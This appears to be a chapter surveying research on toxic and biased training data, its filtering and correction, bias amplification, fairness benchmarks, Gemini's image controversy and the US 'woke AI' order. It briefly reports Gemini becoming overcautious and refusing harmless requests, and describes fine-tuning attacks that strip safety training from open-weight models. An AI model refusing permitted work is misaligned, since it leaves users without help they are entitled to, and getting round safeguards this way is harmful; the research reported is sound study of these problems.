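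Data from ordinary use also reflects who already uses the system. In the earlier example of two user groups, average accuracy was 92.5%, but the system was much less accurate for the smaller group. If half of that group stopped using it, the average would rise to 93.7%, though the system hadn't improved for anyone. People who stay may learn to avoid requests that go badly, which would also raise the average. A system for speakers of a language that earlier versions couldn't handle has no traffic to sample yet.

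Privacy limits what developers should do with chatbot conversations. Outside researchers usually can't see them at all, so only the company that makes a chatbot can measure how it performs in real use, as OpenAI did when it estimated political bias. Public posts are easier to check, which is part of the value of a collection like *HateDay*.

For rare failures, a developer can combine the two kinds of test. Suppose a search of real conversations finds that one in 20,000 involves a user in a suicidal crisis, and the chatbot responds dangerously in 2% of several thousand such conversations written by testers. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one dangerous response per million conversations. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the testers imitate people in distress. If they write short, explicit messages, while real users hint at their intentions over an hour of talk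 about something else, the 2% could be much too low. The search could miss those users for the same reason.

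## Whether to change the training data or correct the model afterwards

A developer who finds a fault when testing a model can either change the training data and train again, or correct the finished model. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to start with the data, while Goldberg and Buckman preferred to deal with abusive language at a later stage. Rogers thought the choice should be decided by experiment and that the two approaches might complement each other. Later experiments suggest that the better approach depends on what the developer is trying to remove.

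### What toxicity filters remove

Filtering is the simplest way to change the data, but it removes more than abuse. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined the pages that the 400-word list kept out of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). They sorted 100,000 of these pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics. In samples they read, 22% of the excluded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list correctly excluded most of these pages, but it also removed some ordinary writing about same-sex marriage and dating.

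The team also used a program to sort pages by variety of English.

| Variety of English | Pages the list removed | Share of the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list removed African American English at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned English. But by these figures, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the dataset even without the list. Dropping the list would do little for its speakers unless developers also collected more of their writing, as Jo and Gebru recommended. The true shares could be higher, because the program was trained on tweets and may have missed the dialect in other kinds of text.

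Classifiers make fewer mistakes than word lists, but filtering with them also has a drawback. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used the toxicity scorer Perspective to filter C4 at five levels of strictness. They trained a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on each version. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The best model on every recognition test was trained on text filtered the opposite way, with the *least* toxic pages removed.

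This supports Goldberg's claim that a model needs to see abuse in order to moderate it. Early exposure helped even though Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled abuse before testing it. The benefit may be small. Books were an especially toxic source in another dataset, the Pile, and removing them reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition scores by only 1.3%.

The strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39% of the text, also lowered average scores on question answering by 2.7%. A filter for poorly written pages removed 54% but raised the scores by 0.7%, so the kind of text removed matters as well as the amount. This quality filter also made models more likely to produce toxic text, as did a filter that removed the best-written pages instead. Developers would have had trouble predicting either effect without training the models.

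### Correcting a finished model

Correcting the model later doesn't avoid a filter's mistakes, because the correction usually needs a classifier or labelled examples too. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic:

- They trained it further on harmless comments.
- They used a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal calculations as it generated text.
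- They combined its predictions with those of a second, smaller model.
- They generated ten versions of each text and kept the least toxic, which is close to what Goldberg and Buckman had suggested.

All four methods reduced toxicity, but they damaged some kinds of language more than others. The team measured much of the damage with *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Adjusting the internal calculations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before correction, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English, and the strongest correction with the second model made it almost 400 times as high.

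Choosing the least toxic of ten texts leaves the model unchanged, so it can't raise perplexity. But paid raters found the chosen texts less fluent than GPT-2's usual output, and more likely to change the subject when the opening was in African American English. The method was also fairly weak, because GPT-2 rarely produced a harmless continuation of a toxic opening.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels. The workers who labelled the comments often mistook African American English for abuse, and many of the truly abusive comments named the minorities they attacked. The corrections therefore steered GPT-2 away from the dialect and the names of minorities as well as from insults. Newer methods may do less damage, but any correction or pretraining filter that relies on such labels risks the same error.

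Later training may also fail to make up for old data, which bears on Bender and colleagues' worry about value-lock. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers. Even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test, scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. Scores fell by 2.8 points for each year the fine-tuning examples were out of date, so recent examples help a great deal but don't fully compensate for old pretraining text. None of these tasks measured whether a model had kept outdated social attitudes.

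### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested changes to the training data together with later corrections to the model. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same clean text from C4, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then corrected the models in several ways and scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100.

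One method, *steering*, changes the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text internally. Researchers find the direction in which these numbers differ between toxic and harmless text, and push them towards the harmless end while the model generates output. Another, *preference training*, uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the better one. The table shows results on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen concerns 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of opening lines that tend to provoke toxic continuations.

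| Correction | ToxiGen: clean data | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
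| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After every correction it was the less toxic of the two, though with ordinary fine-tuning the difference was only about two points.

Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and it hurt the 4chan model more. It is fairer to compare corrections that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. Preference training gives stronger evidence, because it did about the same damage to each model and reduced toxicity much more in the 4chan model on both sets of prompts.

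Li and colleagues think the 4chan text helps because it gives the model a more distinct representation of toxicity. They define a feature's *entanglement* with other features as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is the direction of length one that represents feature i, and vⱼ is the direction for another feature. If toxicity and medicine had an overlap of 0.8, moving one unit away from toxicity would also move the model 0.8 units along the direction for medicine, and might spoil what it wrote about illness. In tiny models trained on artificial sequences, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples reduced this. The larger models fitted the explanation, since simple classifiers that read their internal numbers recognised toxic text about one percentage point more often in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean one.

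The results support Goldberg's approach for developers who will correct their models before release. They don't support natural proportions, because a dataset that is one-tenth 4chan is not a representative sample of English. Deliberately adding toxic text is a kind of rebalancing, and Li and colleagues found that steering worked less well when the share of that text rose above 10%. The best share could be different for a much larger model. A developer who plans to release the uncorrected model has good reason to leave out the 4chan text.

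### Removing a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success removing text. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can undo most safety training on such a model by fine-tuning it for a few hundred steps or fewer, so the team tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology at all.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two listed terms such as "pathogen", or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back, which reduced the share removed from that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

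The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and on that version the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

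They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that the team had protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke the protection added after training, but did not give the filtered models any of the knowledge they lacked.

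Someone with enough suitable text could presumably still teach a filtered model the subject, though collecting the text would take money and expertise. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt. One of the later safeguards, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made it harder to use the model this way. Filtering and correction therefore complemented each other, as Rogers had expected. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied a passage containing the answer.

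### Manner and knowledge

These findings seem to conflict, since Li and colleagues made models safer by adding bad text and O'Brien and colleagues did so by removing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one concerns a propensity and the other concerns knowledge. Rudeness is a propensity, a way of behaving that requires no precise information. A model trained on clean text can still address people, describe them and express dislike, so it takes little to make it insulting. A laboratory technique is knowledge, and only a few documents may explain it. If a developer removes all of them, the model can't easily work out the details from the rest of the web.

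The team has some evidence for this. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful content. These did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two main experiments used models of different sizes and different measures. Li and colleagues mostly measured how toxic a model's output was after correction, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model remained ignorant of the removed subject after an attack. A better test would remove both toxic text and a technical subject from the same training data, then apply the same corrections and attacks.

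Social stereotypes are probably closer to manner than to technical knowledge. A model can learn to call doctors "he" from almost any text that mentions doctors, so developers can't prevent this by deleting a small set of documents. They could instead balance the data so that male and female doctors appear equally often, but this works only if balanced data lead to a balanced model.

### How models exaggerate group differences

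*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured bias amplification in models that interpret photographs. Its clearest example comes from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with what people are doing. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the images that the trained model labelled as cooking.

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues calculate the share of men as

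b = c(activity, man) / [c(activity, man) + c(activity, woman)],

where c counts the images with that combination. They measure amplification by how much further the model's predictions lean towards the more common gender than the training data do. For cooking it is 17 percentage points. The average was 5.0 points for activities in imSitu, and 3.6 points for everyday objects in COCO, another set of photographs.

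Amplification can occur when a model relies on correlations because a picture is unclear. Suppose that 33 of 100 cooks are men and the model can recognise only half of those men. If it predicts "woman" for the others, it will report about 16 men, close to the actual result. These predictions make sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but together they make men who cook seem half as common as they are.

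Zhao and colleagues corrected this after training by adjusting the predictions for a large batch of images together. They aimed to keep the share of men for each activity within five percentage points of its share in the training data. This reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training data. The correction brings a model closer to its data, which Goldberg wanted, but someone who thinks 33% is too low would have to set a different target.

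### Whether balanced data produce balanced models

If a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data, balancing the data should stop the exaggeration. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* by discarding images from COCO and imSitu until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. They trained models to recognise only the objects or activities, then used a second program to predict the gender of the person in each picture from the model's output. Half of the people were men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

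The program can sometimes guess gender correctly even if the model is unbiased, because true labels such as "handbag" can reveal it. The team therefore also had the program guess from the true labels, after adding enough random errors to make them as inaccurate as the model's predictions. They counted the difference between the two success rates as amplification.

| Training data | Correct guesses from the model's output | Correct guesses from the labels | Amplification (points) |
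|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing the data hardly changed the amplification. Wang and colleagues think this is because people can only balance a dataset for features they have labelled. Suppose men and women appear equally often in pictures of cooking, but many of these pictures also include children. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women elsewhere in the data, the model will predict cooking too often for women.

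The result is less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. In COCO, balancing lowered the program's success in guessing gender from the model's output by seven points, so it removed some information about gender. The comparison may also overstate amplification, because the program was given the model's detailed numerical scores but only yes-or-no labels from the data, and detailed scores can contain more information. The loss of images was a bigger problem. Balancing left 6,156 of COCO's 22,826 training images, and the model's F1 score for recognising objects fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

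Wang and colleagues did better by changing the training procedure. They penalised the model whenever a second network could predict gender from the model's internal representation of a picture. With the original COCO images, this cut amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 and lowered F1 by only about one point. With the balanced images, it cut amplification to 2.5, but the F1 score was just 39.0.

In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues studied balancing on a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, mostly on a billion pairs each. Their method balanced men and women overall, reduced the links between gender and occupation, and discarded only about 10% of the data. They distinguished two faults. *Representation bias* is a general preference for one group, such as rating "man" as a better description than "woman"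 for pictures that give no clue to gender. *Association bias* is a link between a group and something else, such as between men and the word "pilot".

Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mainly on the last data a model saw, so a developer could largely correct it by using balanced data for the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on how much of the training run used balanced data, whether that part came first or last, so a short correction at the end did much less to reduce it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend training on balanced data from the start.

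They also tried breaking the links between gender and related items such as briefcases and computers, much as Wang and colleagues' explanation would suggest. This further reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the method could not satisfy so many requirements at once.

Balancing had mixed effects on quality. It removed many pictures of people, which made models better at recognising objects but worse at matching captions to pictures in collections where people are common. With better-filtered data and a newer kind of model, both abilities improved slightly, but bias remained. The team showed this newer model one man and one woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. For the most biased occupation on one set of faces, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 points to 29.9, so it still chose the favoured gender about 65% of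 the time, compared with 69% before.

Balancing can also remove a false clue unrelated to social groups. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. For each of 108 combinations of a disease, a first hospital and a second one, it compared a model trained on the first hospital's images with one trained on both hospitals' images. It tested both models on patients from both hospitals and scored each model by its accuracy on the group it served worst, such as sick patients at the second hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 47 of the 108 cases.

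The likely reason is that disease rates differ between hospitals and a model can identify which hospital an X-ray comes from. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. A model trained on both can improve its predictions by identifying the hospital, but it will then tend to miss pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare. The clues to an image's origin are hard to remove, since a model could identify which of the four hospitals an X-ray came from 73% of the time using a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels.

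Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two hospitals' rates matched. This improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had made them worse, although in 12 of those 45 the combined data still did no better than the first hospital's data alone. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where combining the data hadn't hurt.

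They attribute much of that damage to the loss of images. Raising the pneumonia rate from 1.3% to 6.8% in this way requires discarding about 81% of the second hospital's X-rays. When the team kept the size of the training set fixed, performance fell on 16% of tasks instead of 27%. A developer who can get more X-rays of sick patients from the second hospital would therefore probably do better to add those than to discard X-rays of healthy ones.

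## Which statistics a model's answers should match

When Zhao and colleagues corrected a model that labelled too few cooks as men, they aimed for the share of men in its training photographs. They could have aimed for the share of men among real cooks, or for an even split. Developers of language models face the same choice over how a model should complete a sentence like "The woman works as a". The completions could follow labour statistics, give men and women the same jobs equally often, or do neither.

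### The jobs GPT-2 gave to women and men

For *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues collected 396,000 completions of such sentences from the smallest version of GPT-2. The model is old now, but it was then the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some prompts gave only a gender, and others added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political view, as in "The Hispanic woman works as a". The rest used popular first names from around the world.

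When the prompt gave only a gender, eight jobs made up half of GPT-2's answers for women, and 16 made up half for men. The model described 14% of the women as waitresses and 11% as nurses. The five most common jobs in its answers accounted for 41% of the women, while the top five in US labour statistics account for 17% of women. For men the figures were 24% and 14%.

Kirk and colleagues also checked how each job divides between groups. They had used the same number of prompts for each of eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, so they reweighted the answers to match each group's estimated share of the US workforce.

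After this adjustment, GPT-2's gender split within most jobs was close to the real one, much as Caliskan's team had found for word vectors. Where the two differed, GPT-2's split was usually closer to parity. Its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women hold less than a quarter of the positions, and 6.5 points too low where they hold more than three quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may write more about exceptions, such as men who work as nurses.

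GPT-2 can be accurate about the ratio of women to men in each job and still exaggerate how many women do a few of those jobs. In the US figures, 4% of women are nurses. Suppose 0.5% of men are too, and there are as many men as women. Women then make up 89% of nurses. If a model makes 11% of women and 1.4% of men nurses, women still make up 89% of nurses, but there are nearly three times too many nurses of each sex. So even someone who wants a model to match labour statistics has to specify which ones.

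Labour statistics may also be the wrong comparison for sentences a model writes. GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk, and Kirk and colleagues calculate that each of the roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres in the United States would need more than 70 monks for that figure to be accurate. But they point out that being described as Buddhist in writing is different from being Buddhist. Writers probably mention a man's religion more often when it is relevant to the story, so 4% could be about right for men described as Buddhist even if it is too high for Buddhist men in general.

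Kirk and colleagues are sure that models shouldn't exaggerate the division of jobs between groups, but they leave open whether models should reflect the existing division or correct for it.

### One typical worker for each job

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited newer models in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The models usually gave workers in the same occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender, and Gemini 89%.

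In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model mostly chose the gender that is the minority in the real job, and in 20 of those 27 it chose women. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Women are 15% of engineers, but Gemini made 78% of engineers women, possibly because of Google's efforts to make its output more diverse.

The best guess about each person can produce a bad description of the group, as with the pictures of cooks. If 15% of engineers are women, a model that always describes a man will be right 85% of the time for engineers picked at random. A model that describes men and women in their true proportions will match the engineer's gender only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). But the first model leaves out women altogether, which matters to a company that generates a thousand imaginary customers to test a product.

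The racial differences were larger. Averaged over occupations and models, the White share of workers was 31 percentage points below the official figures and the Black share 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. Even Gemini, whose racial mix was otherwise the most varied, made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Part of the shortfall in White workers may arise because US statistics can count the same person as both White and Hispanic, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of workers more than one label. This difference is unlikely to explain why Black workers were almost absent from many occupations.

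Van der Linden and colleagues measure everything against labour statistics, but they deny that matching those statistics would make a model fair. The workforce reflects past discrimination, and a model that copies it may make the results of that discrimination look natural. They also don't think every departure from the statistics is harmful. Overrepresenting women among engineers might encourage girls to enter the field, but making every housekeeper Hispanic repeats a stereotype about low-status work. They want developers to make these choices explicit and let users adjust them.

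Their results on pay show why users might want that. In the occupations they could compare, the median pay gap between men and women was $7,592 a year in the official data and zero in the profiles from three of the four models. It is reasonable to say that employers should pay men and women equally, but an economist who used these profiles to study household incomes would miss a real difference.

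### What counts as exaggeration

Whether a model exaggerates an imbalance is a descriptive question, but the answer depends on what the model's output is compared with. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared them with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same job, measuring bias amplification as Zhao and colleagues did. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.6 points.

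But the prompts never mentioned gender, while nearly 60% of the captions did. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the women mechanics but only 30% of the men. Among engineers whose captions left gender out, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. Across all occupations, leaving out captions that mentioned gender reduced average amplification to 8.7 points, and also limiting the captions to those worded like the prompts reduced it to 4.4.

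With the workforce figure from van der Linden and colleagues, there are at least four standards for the same pictures.

| Standard | Women among engineers | Verdict on a model that shows 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | Exaggerates the imbalance |
| Training pictures with no gender in the caption | 10% | Matches its data |
| US workforce | 15% | Exaggerates slightly |
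| Even split | 50% | Far too few women |

The comparison with similar captions best shows what the model learned from its data. Users still see one woman in ten, so the comparison doesn't make the result acceptable, but it does suggest a different remedy. If a developer balanced the dataset by adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer", the prompt "engineer" might still produce mostly men. Adding pictures of women captioned just "engineer" would probably help more.

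### Separating facts from values

One way to resolve the dispute is to use more than one standard. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a test should make clear whether its questions are about how the world is or how it should be. They built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

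The descriptive questions cover religion by country, representation in occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. One asks whom a synagogue may consider when hiring an executive director. The normative questions ask, for instance, which of two assumptions about a person would be more harmful, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is

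c / (c + w),

where c is the number of those correct answers and w is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions of the first sort correctly and draws 200 unwarranted distinctions would score 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored almost perfectly on popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring differences between groups. They also found that prompts telling models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might, after such a prompt, reply that neither men nor women were.

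This is good evidence that a rule meant for decisions can worsen answers about facts. The experiments date from late 2024, so current models may do better. The values in the normative half are also open to dispute. One benchmark has questions on whether more effort should go into bringing people from a particular group into an occupation, and "no additional effort" is scored as wrong in half of them. An opponent of affirmative action would reject that scoring. Wang and colleagues accept that people may hold other values, and advise them to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose rather than average all eight.

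### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, a study from Amazon, put both kinds of question to a model about the same people. Its 697 scenarios each describe two candidates with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race, gender, class or age. One candidate belongs to a privileged group and the other to a marginalised one. The researchers asked six models who was likely to be chosen and, separately, who should be. They then calculated

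NDS = NER − NLR.

The *normative–descriptive separation* (NDS) is the share of "should" questions on which a model treats the candidates equally, minus the share of "likely" questions on which it does so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 79% of the "should" questions and about 24% of the "likely" ones, for a score of 0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, because it gave equal answers to most questions of both kinds and, in some areas, gave them more often to "likely" questions than to "should" questions.

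So some models change their answers when the question changes from facts to values. But a high score doesn't show that the predictions are right. In education, three of the models tended to predict that the marginalised candidate would do better, which earns the same score as predicting the opposite. Declining to predict also lowers a model's score, though Bhargava and colleagues concede that it may sometimes be reasonable caution. If discrimination changes an applicant's chances by only a few percentage points, the best answer is probably a slight lean with an explanation, not a confident choice.

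Bhargava and colleagues take equal treatment to be the right answer to the "should" questions, but acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. Their claim that NDS is meaningful under either view isn't quite true. A model that always predicted the privileged candidate would win and always recommended the marginalised one would separate prediction from recommendation perfectly, but its NDS would be zero because it would never give an equal answer.

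The results for hiring and housing are especially hard to interpret because the "should" prompt in these areas included an instruction to select one candidate. The model could treat the candidates equally only by not following it. The average score was 0.00 in hiring and −0.07 in housing, compared with 0.68 in customer service, where both people could get the same outcome. Without the instruction to pick one, GPT-5.5's overall score rose to 0.02.

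The privileged candidate was also listed first in every scenario. When the researchers reversed the order, all six models favoured the candidate listed first. Averaged across both orders, the hiring choices leaned towards the marginalised candidate. An employer using one of these models to break a tie between applicants might therefore get a decision based mainly on the order of the list.

### Prompts that don't specify the question

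People often give a model prompts such as "The woman worked as a" or "write a story about a nurse" without indicating whether they want the world as it is. Wang and colleagues call tests built on such prompts *correlation* benchmarks. They made none themselves, because these prompts have no right answer until someone decides what the output should reflect. More than half of the earlier benchmarks they reviewed were of this type, including the one by Kirk and colleagues.

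Small cues in a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. When Bhargava and colleagues removed single words such as "likely" or "should" from a simplified version of their prompts, a model's average score changed by up to 0.46. Everyday requests often contain no such cues.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving users several options. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so Google Translate can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This works well for a sentence, and a program that makes four pictures at once could vary the people in them. Offering several versions of a long story is less practical. The user could also answer a question about what they want, though few people would tolerate doing so before every request.

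Separating facts from values makes it clearer what a developer is choosing, but in many cases the developer still has to choose a default. Labour statistics seem the best choice when a user wants a thousand profiles of a country's workers. They are much less relevant to one fictional engineer, since a story about a woman engineer doesn't misstate how many there are. If the same model writes a million such stories, the pattern across them could still affect what readers expect, as in Munton's example of children's books.

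Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a standard training method, which rewards a model for good answers, improved answers overall but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, they trained the model to answer both prompts equally well.

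To compare the answers, they rewrote those for one group to refer to the other and scored both sets under the same prompt, because the scoring model could rate the same answer differently depending on whom the prompt mentioned. They report that the method narrowed the gaps and that models still adapted their answers where race or gender mattered. The method avoids imposing one rule on every request, but someone has to label the pairs. Labeling is easy for a question about fixing a printer and harder for one about negotiating a salary, where a woman might want advice that takes discrimination into account.

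### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini app applied a default too widely in February 2024, when it produced historically implausible pictures, including some of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. It did so because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini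 from generating pictures of people three weeks after the feature's launch.

The critics were right about the historical pictures. A prompt for German soldiers in 1943 refers to a particular population, and Raghavan agreed that such prompts should get accurate results. Variety may still be right for pictures of dog walkers. That prompt doesn't name a country, so no table of statistics could settle whom the pictures should show. The episode is weak evidence against rebalancing datasets, because Raghavan blames the tuning, not the proportions of the training data.

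### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump turned the complaint into a US government purchasing rule by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. It argues that Americans will depend on AI for information, and that ideology built into a model makes its answers less reliable.

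The order therefore allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires that answers to factual questions be accurate and note uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to private customers.

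Supporters have a strong case on factual questions. Someone who asks what the Founding Fathers looked like, or how many engineers are women, should get the true answer, and experiments by Wang and colleagues show that instructions to avoid bias can prevent a model from giving it. Supporters can also point to a *Washington Post* analysis described in 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of press reports. The analysis found that on sensitive issues Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning side.

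The order is less helpful when a prompt leaves the question open. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a fault. Suppose a model depicts every engineer as a man, and its developer adjusts it until 15% are women, as in the US workforce. The adjustment makes the output more accurate, but it also deliberately changes how the model represents the sexes. Another listed fault is building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Yet a truthful answer about which of two equally qualified candidates is likely to be hired may have to mention evidence of discrimination.

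Technology companies have mostly objected on practical grounds. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause to apply the principles. According to 商傳媒, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft vague and hard to implement. It argued that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable effort. That argument is a fair objection to punishing a company for one wrong answer, but a weaker one to measuring how often a model gets facts wrong, which testers can do with a large enough sample.

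The rules so far rely heavily on disclosure. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies what to request from vendors, including an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. They need to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", although the order's first example was about images. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, considers the guidance relatively limited because it doesn't prohibit any particular model. But an agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor must then pay for removing the system.

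Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for the whole department in May. The GSA issued its clause around the start of October. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some of the commenters on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. Later that month the Pentagon sent guidance to its purchasing officials, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.
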